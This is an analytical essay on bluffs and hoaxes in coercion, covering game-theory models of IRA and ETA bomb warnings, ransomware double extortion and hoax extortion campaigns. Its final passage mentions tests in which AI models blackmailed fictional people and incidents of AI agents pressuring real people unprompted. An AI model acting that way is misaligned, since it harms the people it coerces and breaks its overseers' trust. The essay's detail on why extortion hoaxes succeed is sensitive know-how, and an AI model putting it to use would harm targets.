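| Z | Political cost of ignoring a true warning | The government loses it |

Responding to a true warning saves the government D1 − D2 in damage and spares it the blame Z. Responding to any warning costs G. The government should therefore respond when its belief that an attack is under way is greater than

G / (D1 − D2 + Z)

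An attacking group that expects a response gets D2 + G if it warns. If it stays silent and no prank arrives, it gets D1 − X. So it warns when X is greater than D1 − D2 − G, which is most likely when it would lose a lot of support over civilian deaths. The prank rate doesn't affect this choice, because a prank would bring the same response as the group's own warning.

A group that is not attacking gets G − Y if it bluffs. If it stays silent, it still gets ωG on average, because a prankster may cause the same evacuation for it. It therefore refrains from bluffing when

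Y > (1 − ω)G

The right-hand side is the disruption a bluff adds beyond what pranksters would have caused anyway. As the prank rate rises, a bluff adds less disruption, but its downside stays the same.

The government's belief depends on what it expects the group to do. If the group warns only when it is attacking, the chance that a warning is true is

α / (α(1 − ω) + ω)

This is the earlier formula for an unproven threat, 1/(1 + n), with the number of hoaxes calculated from the prank rate. If the group warns whether or not it is attacking, a warning carries no information and the chance of an attack stays at α.

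### An example with numbers

Suppose G is 1, D1 − D2 is 8, X is 8, Z is 2, Y is 0.4 and α is 0.08. These values are illustrative, not Brown's. The units could be millions of pounds, with each political cost expressed as the sum the player would pay to avoid it. If each occasion is a day, the group attacks on 8 days in every 100.

The government should respond if the chance of an attack is above 10 percent, since 1 / (8 + 2) is 0.1. An attacking group does slightly better by warning, because it does 8 less damage but gains 1 from the evacuation and avoids a political penalty of 8. When it has no attack planned, it refrains from bluffing only if the prank rate is above 0.6. If the group is honest, a warning has more than a 10 percent chance of being true only while the prank rate is below about 0.78.

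| Prank rate (ω) | Does the group bluff? | Days with a false warning, out of 100 | Chance that a warning is true | Does the government respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Yes | 92 | 8% | No |
| 0.55 | Yes | 92 | 8% | No |
| 0.65 | No | 60 | 12% | Yes |
| 0.75 | No | 69 | 10.4% | Yes |
| 0.85 | No | 78 | 9.3% | No |

The government responds to warnings only when the prank rate is between 0.6 and 0.78. Below that range, it ignores them because it knows that the group would bluff on every quiet day if bluffing worked. Above it, the group is honest, but too many warnings are pranks for the government to act on the true ones.

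The attacking group keeps giving true warnings even when the government ignores them, because it incurs X only if it attacks without warning. Even a warning that nobody can act on may give the group an excuse. Police officers in Northern Ireland described something like this to Brown. IRA members sometimes shouted a warning as they left a bomb in a pub, but the fuse was so short that, in one officer's words, "only your people could get out". Afterwards the group could say it had given a warning.

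### Why more pranks first help and then hurt

When the prank rate rises from 0.55 to 0.65, pranksters are active on about nine more of the quiet days, but the number of days with a false warning falls by a third, from 92 to 60, because the group stops bluffing. The group gains 0.45 from a bluff at the lower rate and 0.35 at the higher one, and loses 0.4 by bluffing at either rate. Once the group has stopped bluffing, every extra prank makes warnings less believable.

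Pranks are an inefficient way to make a group honest. The government ends up 9 better off if it acts on a true warning than if it ignores it, and 1 worse off if it acts on a false one. At a prank rate just above 0.6, it faces eight true warnings and 55 false ones over 100 days, so it gains about 17 by acting on them all. If the penalty for bluffing were slightly more than 1, the group would be honest without any pranks, and the government would gain 72.

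The helpful range can also easily disappear. If Y were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the group would keep bluffing until the prank rate reached 0.8, by which time pranks alone would have made warnings too unreliable to act on. With the other values unchanged, extra pranks can make an unresponsive government respond only if the group attacks on between 6.25 and 10 percent of days. If attacks are more frequent than that, the government should respond even to a group that always bluffs. If they are less frequent, pranks make warnings too unreliable to act on before the group has any reason to be honest.

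Even inside the range, honesty is stable, but so is an outcome in which the group bluffs every day and the government ignores every warning. The group incurs Y only when the government responds, so it loses nothing by bluffing, and the government is right to ignore a group that bluffs every day. Brown rules this out by assuming that a group with nothing to gain or lose from a bluff stays silent. That is reasonable if even an ignored bluff slightly harms the group, but a government that has learned to distrust a group may take a long time to find out that the group has changed.

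A more serious difficulty is that Y may itself depend on the prank rate. The government in the model can't distinguish pranks from bluffs, so it is unclear how the group's supporters would know whom to blame for a false alarm. If the group could pass off half its bluffs as pranks, its expected penalty for bluffing would be 0.2, and the helpful range would disappear. Brown suggests a second reading of Y that avoids this problem, as the punishment leaders impose on members who give warnings without permission. Leaders are more likely than the public to find out which of their members made a call.

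### Experiments with noisy signals

Economists have tested related ideas in laboratory experiments, using "noise" to mean random interference with a message. In a typical experiment, some senders are "high types", whom the receiver wants to choose, and the rest are "low types", whom the receiver wants to avoid. Senders can pay for a stronger message. The types separate if high types pay more, and pool if both types send the same message.

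*Noisy signaling* (2009), a working paper, makes a prediction similar to Brown's. When receivers start out sceptical, a little noise should make separation unstable, but more noise should make it possible again. The published version (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) makes the same prediction and also reports experimental results. Participants separated at low noise, where the theory said they could not, and moved towards pooling as noise increased. High types who still wanted to stand out had to spend more. Brown acknowledges that the experiment did not bear out the prediction, but he believes that his interviews with militants and police support it.

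Jeitschko and Normann (2011), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, obtained a result that looks more favourable. They had 160 people take turns as workers and managers over 40 rounds. Each worker was a high or low type and chose an effort level between 25 and 65. Hiring aside, high types did best at 50 and low types at 40. Managers earned a bonus for hiring high types and turning down low ones, while workers of either type earned a bonus for being hired. In half the sessions managers saw the worker's exact effort, and in the other half they saw it with a random error, usually of a few points up or down.

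With noise, 62.8 percent of workers' choices were above their own preferred level, compared with 47.8 percent without it. Some of this extra signalling was dishonest, because low types exaggerated by working harder to look like high types. Low types chose an effort between 40 and 50 only 6 percent of the time without noise but 39 percent of the time with it, presumably because a middling effort no longer revealed their type.

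When two-thirds of workers were high types, the gap between the two types' average efforts was 4.0 points without noise and 5.8 with it. This is roughly what the theory predicted, although the evidence for the difference is borderline. Managers did not get better at choosing. They hired 47 percent of low types without noise and 57 percent with it, and the share of high types they hired fell slightly, though these changes could be due to chance. Even so, a sender can behave more honestly while the receiver is no better informed, because the noise that encourages honesty also makes the message harder to interpret.

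The experiments' results probably differ because their signalling costs differed. Jeitschko and Normann explain that both types in the study by de Haan and colleagues preferred the same message when they ignored its effect on the receiver, and that every step away from it had a real cost. Participants who found it too expensive to stand out could therefore pool, all sending the same message. In Jeitschko and Normann's design, the two types preferred different efforts from the start, and the first small increase cost almost nothing. Under noise, some extra effort was always worthwhile, and their theory rules out pooling.

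A bomb warning is closer to the first design in one respect, because a group would make the same telephone call whether or not it was attacking. But Brown's result depends on a feature that neither experiment reproduces. Noise in the laboratory can change messages in both directions, whereas pranks can only turn silence into a false warning. And a militant group gains from an evacuation caused by a prankster, just as it would from one it caused itself. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against his model, though they show that people may not follow such predictions even in a simple game with clear payoffs.

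Other theoretical work also suggests that noise has no single effect on honesty. Truyts's *Stochastic Signaling* considers a receiver who has some independent information about the sender, as police might from an informant. Making that information more accurate can increase or reduce costly signalling, depending on what the receiver believed beforehand. In some cases, better outside information leaves the receiver with less accurate beliefs overall, because the senders' own signals become less informative.

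### The IRA kept bluffing

The flood of hoax calls in London in the 1970s was not enough to make the IRA honest there, since its largest bluffs came later. On 17 December 1991 it threatened the capital's main railway stations, and the police shut the whole commuter network. One small bomb exploded near a station. According to Brown, the closure stranded 1,000 trains and 450,000 passengers and cost £50 million.

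The IRA bluffed again in the spring of 1997, when real violence might have set back peace negotiations. False warnings about English motorways on 26 March and 3 April cost £80 million. Between 18 and 21 April, others closed Heathrow, Gatwick, Luton and Stansted airports, the M6 motorway, railway lines around Leeds, several London Underground stations and Trafalgar Square. Nobody was hurt. A former member told Brown that the IRA called this tactic "the 10p", after the price of a payphone call.

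These bluffs worked because the IRA had so often told the truth. Less than a year before the 1997 closures, it had destroyed much of central Manchester after giving a true warning. After one of the 1997 bluffs, the British transport secretary said he would rather investigate every threat than risk deaths and injuries. In the model's terms, Z and D1 − D2 were so large that the government was willing to respond even when a warning was probably false.

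The number of hoax calls also overstates the prank rate that mattered to the IRA. Unlike an ordinary prankster, the IRA could close every railway into London, partly because it used code words and trusted intermediaries to set its messages apart. Among warnings with those marks, the prank rate may have been close to zero. In the example above, a bluff is worth 0.3 to the group at a prank rate of 0.7, but 0.95 at a rate of 0.05. A group that makes its true warnings easier to recognise therefore also makes its bluffs more valuable. Brown similarly argues that by distinguishing their warnings from pranks, militants helped the government respond but also enabled themselves to carry out "a few spectacular hoax warnings".

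Former IRA members told Brown that they did not use false warnings regularly. His explanation is that groups limit their bluffs so that the government keeps listening. This assumes that groups look ahead, whereas his game covers a single occasion and has a group bluff either on every quiet day or never. In the example, eight true warnings in 100 days justify responding to up to 72 false ones. If pranksters already send false warnings on 28 of those days, a patient group can cause about 44 more false alarms and still be believed. If pranksters send them on 64 days, it can cause only about eight.

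Pranks would then replace bluffs even if each bluff were still tempting on its own. This seems a more realistic way for hoaxes to make a group honest than the sudden switch in Brown's game, but it helps the government less. As long as the group bluffs as often as the pranks allow, the government faces 72 false alarms either way.

### ETA and the Hipercor bombing

ETA, the Basque group, had a stricter policy. It gave incomplete or misleading warnings to lead police into danger, but Antton Etxebeste told Brown that it never gave a warning unconnected to a real attack. Such warnings "would have discredited us", he said. Counterterrorism experts in Spain's Guardia Civil, a national police force, confirmed his account to Brown but did not want to be quoted.

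Brown attributes the difference to ETA having more to lose if people stopped believing its warnings. The gain from bluffing does not explain it, because ETA could have disrupted Spanish transport as easily as the IRA disrupted Britain's. Etxebeste pointed to attacks in which a warning had failed to save people. The worst was at Hipercor, a Barcelona supermarket, in 1987. ETA telephoned warnings about forty minutes before a bomb exploded in the car park, but the police did not get people out in time, and 21 died. Spanish courts later held the police responsible, citing their slow response and careless search.

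That finding came too late to help ETA. The day after the bombing, 750,000 people demonstrated against the group in Barcelona. According to Brown, there were no street protests on that scale in Northern Ireland after Bloody Friday, although the IRA lost support and money. ETA accepted responsibility for Hipercor and expressed regret, but Etxebeste accused the police of setting a trap by failing to act. Afterwards the group sent its warnings through several intermediaries at once so the police could not deny having received them. Etxebeste described ETA's refusal to give purely false warnings as part of the same effort to be believed.

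This explanation warrants some caution because it comes from ETA's side and presents the group as both truthful and wronged. ETA's honesty also did not extend to police officers who answered its calls. A count of ETA's false warnings before and after 1987 would be a better test than a participant's memory.

Brown treats the two groups as support for his prediction that frequent pranks make militants bluff less. The groups did worry about pranks and worked to distinguish their own warnings from them. But neither seems to have refrained from bluffing for the reason in the formal model, which is that pranksters were already causing enough disruption. ETA's stated reason was its credibility, which corresponds to a high Y and would have applied even without pranks. It is plausible that pranks made credibility more valuable by giving the police more reason to doubt each call, but two groups with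 different histories are not enough to separate this effect from the other differences between them.

### Whether bluffing damages a group

The argument for honesty assumes that bluffing hurts the bluffer, and researchers disagree about how much it does. According to Mahoney's review of Brown's later book, Brown argues that groups that bluff too often are likely to damage their reputations. But in *Empty Threats*, Mahoney (2020) examined bluffs by Boko Haram in Nigeria, Jamaat-ul-Ahrar in Pakistan and the Real IRA, a splinter group of the Provisional IRA, and found that the groups suffered little harm from them. They bluffed to outdo rivals, undermine peace settlements and frighten civilians.

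If Y is that low, pranks can do little to make a group honest. With a Y of 0.05 in the example, the group would keep bluffing until the prank rate passed 0.95, well above the rate at which the government stops responding.

The disagreement may come partly from the kind of false statement involved. The bluffs in Brown's book are threats about a later date. Nobody can say when a group has failed to carry out a threat to attack a city some day, whereas a false bomb warning with a stated time is soon exposed. ETA might therefore have had good reason to protect the credibility of its warnings, while other groups could make vague threats with little risk. The three groups in Mahoney's study also had different aims from ETA, and frightening civilians requires less trust than persuading the police to evacuate a supermarket.

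Nicole Tishler studied which groups make false threats. Her 2018 article in Perspectives on Terrorism compares groups that have made at least one with groups that never have. One sample has 81 groups from a database of terrorism involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the other has 42 groups from a Canadian database. She chose the first partly because groups interested in such extreme weapons seem the least likely to make false threats.

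She based several of her hypotheses on what a group wants its supporters to think. She expected bluffs from nationalist groups that want to look like a legitimate alternative government, and from animal-rights, environmental and anti-abortion groups, whose beliefs may discourage killing. She expected fewer from religious groups, which may see no advantage in sparing lives, and from radical splinter groups that want to look more extreme than the organisation they left. Loosely organised groups might bluff more because individual members can act without the leaders' approval. If so, the discipline in Brown's second reading of Y would be weakest in these loosely organised groups, which need it most.

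Tishler also hypothesizes that groups with few serious attacks will not bluff, because nobody would believe them. If so, a record of real violence would encourage bluffing by making it effective, even though it also gives the group a reputation to lose. The IRA of the 1990s fits that description. Honest warnings and occasional bluffs can be part of the same strategy, because the honest warnings make the bluffs believable.

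The *Perspectives on Terrorism* article reports that the comparison found clear predictors of which groups bluff but could not establish why they do. Several motives can fit the same false threat, and different groups can bluff for different reasons. Tishler's *Fake Terrorism*, the dissertation behind the article, identifies five broad classes of groups that bluff. The Canadian data also showed that the international databases leave out many false threats, so a group whose bluffs went unrecorded will look more honest than it was.

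### Bluffs in demands for money

Brown's mechanism does not carry over directly to extortion. A militant group that wants disruption benefits when a prankster empties a station, so it can leave the false warnings to others. An extorter gets nothing when a hoaxer collects a ransom, so other people's hoaxes don't replace his own bluffs. They also make his real demands harder to believe.

Hoaxes could still discourage an extorter from bluffing if he has a reputation to protect. A bluff is exposed only when the target refuses to pay and nothing happens. Hoaxes make targets refuse more often, which exposes more bluffs.

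Suppose a known group demands $2.5 million but can't carry out its threat, and a target's refusal would expose the bluff and cost the group $1 million in future payments. If half of targets pay, the bluff earns $750,000 on average. If hoaxes reduce the share that pays to 20 percent, the bluff loses $300,000 on average, and the group does better to demand money only when it can carry out its threat.

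But hoaxes also reduce the value of the reputation that keeps the group honest, because they make future targets less likely to pay. If the cost of exposure falls in proportion to the payment rate, from $1 million to $400,000, the bluff becomes profitable again, with an average gain of $180,000. Hoaxes therefore encourage honesty only if the group's reputation keeps most of its value, for example because the group can prove its later threats in some other way.

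An anonymous extorter who expects to make only one demand has no reputation to protect, so he loses nothing when a target calls his bluff. Other people's hoaxes therefore reduce what he can earn from lying without making telling the truth more profitable.

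## How real threats are told apart from hoaxes

A target that receives twenty demands can try to tell them apart by asking each sender for evidence. A sender with a real bomb or real stolen files can often produce something that a hoaxer can't. Good evidence can restore most of the leverage that hoaxes take away, but only if it is hard to fake and the target has the time and resources to check it.

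### Code words, voices and repeated calls

According to Brown, the IRA usually telephoned its warnings to an organisation that had some local standing and would pick up quickly, such as a newsroom, a hospital or the Samaritans, a charity that runs suicide helplines. That organisation then passed the message to the police. Staff learned to recognise the calls. A journalist told Brown that you knew a call was serious when the caller asked whether you had a pen and paper, because he wanted the details taken down correctly.

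The IRA often made several calls about the same bomb. It made nine before the 1993 Bishopsgate bombing in London's financial district. A former member said that after two or three calls, the emergency services knew a warning was probably real. According to Brown, a drunk, or a student who wanted the day off, might not have the initiative or the phone numbers to make several calls. A determined hoaxer could still do so.

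To give a warning, ETA's callers played an electronically distorted recording of a woman's voice. The distortion was originally meant to keep the police from identifying the speaker. ETA used the same sound when it claimed attacks, so newsrooms came to recognise it, and Antton Etxebeste described it to Brown as "a code of authentication". For bombs hidden on beaches and railway lines, which have no street address, ETA left a map for a news organisation or rescue service to collect days or weeks beforehand, then telephoned on the day to say which stretch to clear. Etxebeste said the maps were for precision, but a call that referred to a map the newsroom already had could hardly have come from a hoaxer.

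The IRA's best-known way of showing that a call was genuine was a code word. The leadership chose a word that would sound odd in conversation (one was Kerrygold, a brand of butter) and gave it to the newsrooms and other organisations that took the IRA's calls. To introduce a new word, it quoted the old one. Code words sometimes became public. In 1974, for example, a newspaper report on a bombing at Heathrow airport printed the one the caller had used.

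### What the police did with the codes

Brown's interviews contradict the popular account that police acted on coded warnings and ignored the rest. News organisations passed on every warning they received, coded or not, and some told the police only that the caller had used a recognised word, not which one. A retired chief superintendent with 31 years' service in Northern Ireland had never seen a list of code words in a police station, and said that a code word "made no difference to the response".

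Peter Gurney, who dismantled IRA bombs in London, recalled that the police there could receive 200 hoax calls in a day, at least fifty of them with alleged code words. Hoaxers had read about the use of code words and made up their own, and he said his colleagues had no way to tell which were real.

Gurney's figures show that a code word is much stronger evidence when police can check it. Suppose one real, coded warning arrives on a day with 200 hoaxes, 50 of which also give a code word. If nobody can check the words, each of the 51 coded calls has a 2 percent chance of being real, compared with 0.5 percent for a call picked at random from all 201. If the police could check, and only one of the 200 hoaxers knew the current word, a call that gave it would have a 50 percent chance of being real. The code word's likelihood ratio is about 4 in the first case and 200 in the second.

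The chief superintendent probably thought the codes irrelevant because even a 0.5 percent chance of a bomb may be enough to send a patrol. The codes had more influence on what officers did when they arrived. A retired superintendent said that if the radio dispatcher mentioned a recognised word, his officers would "treat it as the IRA" and assume that a bomb or an ambush was more likely. A former Special Branch officer said that a quick look might be enough when a call had no code word, did not sound credible and had no intelligence to support it. The codes also helped when a bomb failed to explode, because the IRA could ring again with the same word and the police would know that the call came from the people who had planted the device.

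Special Branch officers told Brown that the codes' main purpose was diplomatic. IRA leaders sometimes negotiated with the British government through envoys, and a code word showed that a new envoy spoke for them. A code word given with a warning before an explosion also proved that the leaders had authorised the attack, and so showed that they controlled the violence. One officer compared this control to a tap that the leaders could turn on and off, and a government considering a concession needs to know that they have it.

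This account relies on a few intelligence officers. Brown says that only senior people on either side would have known about the diplomatic use, which is plausible but makes the claim hard to check. Even a code that reliably identified the caller did not prove he was telling the truth, as the IRA's large bluffs of the 1990s showed.

### Ransom demands and stolen data

Newsrooms had decades to learn to recognize the IRA's calls, but most extorters deal with a target once and have to convince it within days. Ransomware gangs are the best-documented example. Their threat to keep files locked needs little proof, because the victim can see that the files are locked. Since about 2019, many gangs have also threatened to publish data they say they copied before locking the files, a tactic called double extortion. The victim often can't tell whether the gang copied anything, especially if the attackers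 deleted the logs.

*Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) examined 452 attacks on organisations, 354 reported to the Dutch police and 98 handled by a company that helps victims respond. About half of the cases showed signs of data theft, and the rest remained uncertain even in hindsight. Among the cases where the researchers were fairly confident either way, 37.5 percent of victims paid when the gang had stolen data and 28.9 percent when it hadn't. The average demand after negotiation was about €1.8 million with theft and €135,000 without it.

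Two follow-up studies did not confirm the difference in payment rates. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) analysed 481 incidents from largely the same records and took account of backups, revenue and the course of the negotiation. Data theft no longer predicted whether a victim paid, while having working backups made payment much less likely. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright) cites another follow-up, of 429 attacks, which also found no significant effect on how often victims paid. Those who did pay, however, paid 5.5 times as much when the gang had stolen data. Theft therefore seems to raise the price more reliably than the chance of payment, though some of the higher price may reflect richer victims.

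The 2023 study includes six cases that show how victims judged the gangs' claims. In four, the gang claimed in its ransom note to have taken data but gave no evidence, and none of the victims was convinced. Two of the four paid anyway because their backups were inadequate. The gangs never published data from any of the four, so the victims were probably right to doubt the claims, though police officers told the researchers that gangs sometimes publish only large organisations' files.

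In the other two cases the gang sent a list of the files it had taken. One victim had backups but saw that the list included customers' data, and paid to keep it private. The other decided from the list that the files didn't matter and refused to pay, and the gang published them. A list that makes the theft believable also lets the victim judge how harmful publication would be. The gang can't easily judge this itself, since it may be looking at millions of files in a foreign language. In the double-sided model, not knowing this lowers the attacker's expected takings by anywhere from nothing to more than 20 percent.

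### A game about evidence

Meurs and colleagues built a signalling game to work out when a gang would send evidence and when a victim should believe it. In the game, the gang's attempt to copy data succeeds with probability α. The victim knows α, but only the gang knows whether the attempt succeeded. The gang then names a ransom and decides whether to send evidence of theft, such as a list of files. This evidence costs more to produce if the gang has stolen nothing. Finally, the victim pays or refuses.

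Let V be the extra cost of recovering without the gang's key, T the damage if stolen data is published, and F the legal and other costs of paying a ransom. If the victim puts the chance of theft at b, the most it should pay is

V + bT − F

The game has five stable outcomes, depending on what evidence costs the gang and what the victim stands to lose.

| Who sends evidence | Most the victim will pay | When this is stable |
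|---|---|---|
| Only gangs that stole data | V + T − F with evidence, V − F without | V is above F, and evidence adds more to the ransom than it costs a real thief but less than it costs to fake |
| Only gangs that stole data | V + T − F with evidence, nothing without | The same, but V is below F |
| All gangs | V + αT − F | Faking evidence costs less than it adds to the ransom |
| No gangs | V + αT − F | Even real evidence costs more than it adds |
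| No gangs | Nothing | The same, and V + αT is below F |

The researchers then used their data to choose rough values of 0.6 for α, 20 for V, and 10 each for T and F. They judged that evidence, real or fake, costs little to produce compared with these amounts. The most likely outcome is therefore the third in the table, in which every gang sends evidence of theft and the victim learns nothing from it.

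With these values, every gang can charge 16. If liars could not imitate the evidence, real thieves would charge 20 and the others 10, so the lies cost a real thief a fifth of his ransom. In the earlier example, nineteen hoaxes reduced an unproven demand by 95 percent. The loss is smaller here because most claims of theft in the calibrated game are true, and because half of the 20 is for unlocking files, which nobody doubts are locked. If only one claim in twenty were true and the other values stayed the same, the ransom would fall to 10.5, with 10 of it for the key.

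The liars in this game are also unusual because they have broken into the victim's network. An intruder can list files without copying them, so a file list is poor evidence that he took anything. It is much better evidence that the sender is not an outsider who makes threats at random and has never seen the network.

### Why penalising false claims can backfire

Making false claims more expensive can help the gangs, as an example from Meurs and colleagues shows. Suppose α is 0.6, V is 7, T is 6 and F is 5, and that real evidence costs a gang 1. If fake evidence costs 2.5, all gangs send evidence and each collects 5.6. After paying for the evidence, they make about 4 on average. If fake evidence costs 7.5, the gangs without real evidence stop faking it. Those with real evidence then collect 8 each and the others collect 2, and the average profit rises to about 5.

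The average ransom is 5.6 with or without the penalty, so victims are no better off, and the gangs' extra profit comes entirely from the money they no longer spend on faking evidence. The penalty raises their profit only when it is large enough to make the evidence believable. A smaller penalty that raised the cost of faking from 2.5 to 3.5 would have reduced average profit to about 3.6, as intended, because every gang would still find it worthwhile to send evidence.

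I would not read too much into the exact figures, because they rest on the assumption that the gang can always extract the most the victim is willing to pay.

In real negotiations, victims may keep some of the difference, and a victim that recognises a false claim at least avoids paying for silence about data that nobody has.

### What the gangs can prove

Hoevel (2025), in *Credibility Signals in Ransomware Negotiation Chats*, read 105 real chats between victims and five ransomware gangs and identified six kinds of signal that the gangs used to seem credible. These included proof of stolen data and test decryption, in which the victim sends a locked file and the gang returns it readable. Test decryption takes little effort from either side, and someone who didn't lock the files can't do it.

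A victim can also expose a false claim by asking about it. In one chat quoted by Meurs and colleagues, the Akira gang opened by saying it was preparing a list of the data it had taken. It soon admitted it had taken none, and repeated this when the victim asked which files it had. It still wanted $1 million for the decryption key and offered to decrypt two or three files to show the key worked.

A successful test shows that the gang can unlock the files, but not that it will. For *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*, Voce and Morgan (2026) interviewed 33 Australian victims. One negotiated a small discount, and the gang offered to unlock one file as proof, but he never believed he would get the rest back and broke off contact. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion in theory. If a gang has no reputation to protect, it gains nothing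 by returning the files after payment, so a rational victim shouldn't pay.

Ransomware gangs have a fairly good record of unlocking files once victims pay. Of the 119 paying victims in the 2025 Dutch study, three never received a key, eight received one that was late or only partly worked, and at least nine faced a further demand. Victims notice at once if a key fails, and others hear about it.

No such check exists for a promise to delete stolen data. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid it to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a newer problem. In June 2026 a gang called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market-intelligence company, and reportedly received a ransom to delete them. A second criminal group with genuine samples of the same data then began making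 its own demands. The samples did not prove that this group was the only one holding the data, or that paying it would end the matter.

### How often victims pay

Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19 percent of the victims its subsidiary Coveware handled in the second quarter of 2026 paid, the lowest rate on record. When the gang had stolen data but locked nothing, 15 percent paid. That rate was probably higher when this kind of extortion was new. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent paid in a 2021 campaign against users of Accellion's file-transfer software, when victims had little confidence that they could find out what the gang had taken.

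Other sources report different payment rates. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the share of the security company GuidePoint's clients who paid fell from 50 percent to just under 21 percent in a year, though the latest figure covers only 29 cases. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that 48 percent of victims with locked files paid, about the same as in earlier years. The Sophos and Coveware figures may both be accurate, because Sophos surveyed organisations whose files the attackers had locked, while Coveware's figures come from its own clients and include thefts where every system kept working.

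Hoaxes probably explain little of the decline at Coveware. The company attributes it to victims' doubts about what happens after they pay, and those doubts would remain even if every claim of theft were true. Stolen data can still bring large payments when the victim has much to lose. In the same quarter, the average payment rose to $1.9 million, mainly because a gang that stole legal records from prominent law firms collected a few very large sums. The median was $150,000.

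### Demands with no proof

Many demands come from people who have never been near the target's computers or buildings. Four well-known campaigns had very different results.

In early 2025, executives at American companies were mailed letters in the name of BianLian, a real ransomware gang. The senders claimed that the gang had stolen the company's data, and they demanded between $250,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin. Some letters included an old password. Security companies that investigated found no sign of a break-in, and the FBI warned in March that it had found no connection between the senders and the gang. No company is publicly known to have paid.

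On 13 December 2018, schools, businesses and newspapers in several countries received emails saying that somebody had hidden a bomb in the building and would set it off unless the recipient paid $20,000 in bitcoin. Many evacuated. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security arm, found 17 payment addresses in the emails. Only two had received any money, each less than a dollar.

In the spring of 2016, a group calling itself the Armada Collective emailed businesses, threatening to knock their websites offline by overwhelming them with traffic unless they paid. It typically demanded between 10 and 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000. The internet company Cloudflare heard from more than 100 recipients and found none that the group had later attacked. The senders reused payment addresses, so they couldn't have known who had paid. They still collected more than $100,000.

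Senders of sextortion emails claim to have filmed the recipient watching pornography and threaten to send the video to friends and family. In *Spams Meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019), Paquet-Clouston, Romiti and colleagues traced payments linked to 4.3 million such emails and estimated that one operation earned at least $1.3 million in eleven months. That is about 30 cents per email collected, though the senders must have sent many more emails.

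| Campaign | Typical demand | Apparent evidence | Known income |
|---|---|---|---|
| BianLian letters, 2025 | $250,000 to $500,000 | A real gang's name, sometimes an old password | None |
| Bomb emails, December 2018 | $20,000 | None | Less than $2 |
| "Armada Collective" emails, 2016 | $4,600 to $23,000 | The name of a group that had carried out attacks | More than $100,000 |
| Sextortion emails, 11 months | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | Often an old password | At least $1.3 million |

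These are minimum figures, since investigators can miss payment addresses and embarrassed victims keep quiet.

### Why some empty threats earn money

Talos found signs that the same people had sent both the bomb emails and the sextortion emails, which makes comparing the two especially useful. The bomb emails went to organisations, where whoever opened one would tell a manager, who would call the police. The police could search the building, and within hours they knew that hundreds of other places had received the same message. Someone who receives a sextortion email may be too ashamed to show it to anyone, and so may never learn that it is a common fraud.

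An old password can also mislead a recipient into thinking that the sender has been inside his computer. Criminals can obtain huge numbers of passwords from past breaches of other companies, so an old password accompanies hoaxes at least as often as real intrusions. Some of the victims Voce and Morgan interviewed worked this out. One recognised a password he had set up in 2003, saw that nothing on his computer had changed, and deleted the messages. Another asked his IT department and a friend, who reassured him. A third panicked and for "a split second" considered paying.

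The Armada Collective emails were more believable because a real group using that name had taken websites offline in late 2015, and a recipient who looked up the name would have found reports of those attacks. No attack followed whether or not a recipient paid. Those who paid therefore had no reason to doubt their decision, while those who refused each knew only about their own case. Cloudflare could tell that the threats were empty because it had heard from so many recipients.

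The BianLian letters also used someone else's name, but they demanded sums that companies would not normally pay without involving lawyers, directors and technical investigators. A larger demand gives the target more reason to check. A sextortion victim might pay $800 to stop worrying, while a company facing a demand for $350,000 can spend $20,000 on investigators and still save most of the money if the threat is a hoax.

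Cheap hoaxes can make money even if very few recipients believe them. In the earlier model, imitation pushes the share of recipients who pay towards the cost of a hoax divided by the amount demanded. If an email costs a tenth of a cent to send and asks for $1,000, it breaks even when one recipient in a million pays. Whether a threat still makes money is therefore almost no guide to whether a sensible target should believe it.

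### Who pays for checking

Return to the target facing $100 million in harm, with an even chance that paying prevents it. Suppose that it can check any demand at a cost of K, that the check is always right, and that every genuine coercer can pass it. With n hoaxes for each real threat, the target has to make n + 1 checks to find one real demand. Checking is worthwhile only if the demand is below

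qH − (n + 1)K

The table shows the most that a genuine coercer could obtain.

| Hoaxes per real threat | No check possible | Check costs $100 | Check costs $10,000 | Check costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | $2.5 million | $50 million | $49.8 million | $48 million |
| 199 | $250,000 | $50 million | $48 million | $30 million |
| 1,900 | about $26,000 | $49.8 million | $31 million | about $26,000 |

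When checks are cheap, even 1,900 hoaxes for each real threat barely reduce a genuine coercer's leverage. When a check costs $100,000, that many hoaxes make it pointless for the target to look for the real demand, and the coercer is no better off than if he had no proof. The target pays for the checks and the coercer loses leverage, while the hoaxer loses almost nothing. The senders of the 2018 bomb emails made less than $2, and the people they targeted lost a day's work or schooling.

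Claims of stolen files are among the easiest to check, because the target has the originals and can compare a sample with them in minutes. It is harder to find out how much else the sender took. Veeam argues that companies should be able to establish for themselves which data left their systems. With good logs, a company can dismiss a false claim without asking for proof and assess a real theft without relying on the thief's account.

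A threat of future physical harm gives the target nothing to compare. If the sender says that a bomb is already in the building, the police can search, but this can be expensive. At the Indian airlines' estimate of $350,000 for a full response, checking 200 threats to find one real one would cost $70 million, more than the $50 million that conceding could save. The search may still be right for safety, but finding the bomb ends the threat, so a search never gives the target a reason to pay.

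A search may find nothing if a real attack is still a month away. Experts can judge whether a sender's account of his weapon makes sense, but someone can understand a weapon without having one. An earlier attack is better evidence if the sender can show that he carried it out, as the IRA did with its code words. This shows only that he was able and willing to do harm once, so the target still has to guess whether he could do it again and whether he would stop if given what he wanted.

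## When the coercer is an autonomous AI

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that can send emails, run code or use other tools without a person approving each step. If an agent made a coercive threat on its own initiative, the target would still have to judge whether the threat was real and whether conceding would help. Both are harder to judge when the sender has no name or track record and may be running as many copies.

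No AI is publicly known to have made a mass-casualty threat that it could carry out. The available evidence comes from tests in which models blackmailed fictional people, cases of criminals using AI as a tool, and a few incidents in which AI agents pressured real people without being asked to.

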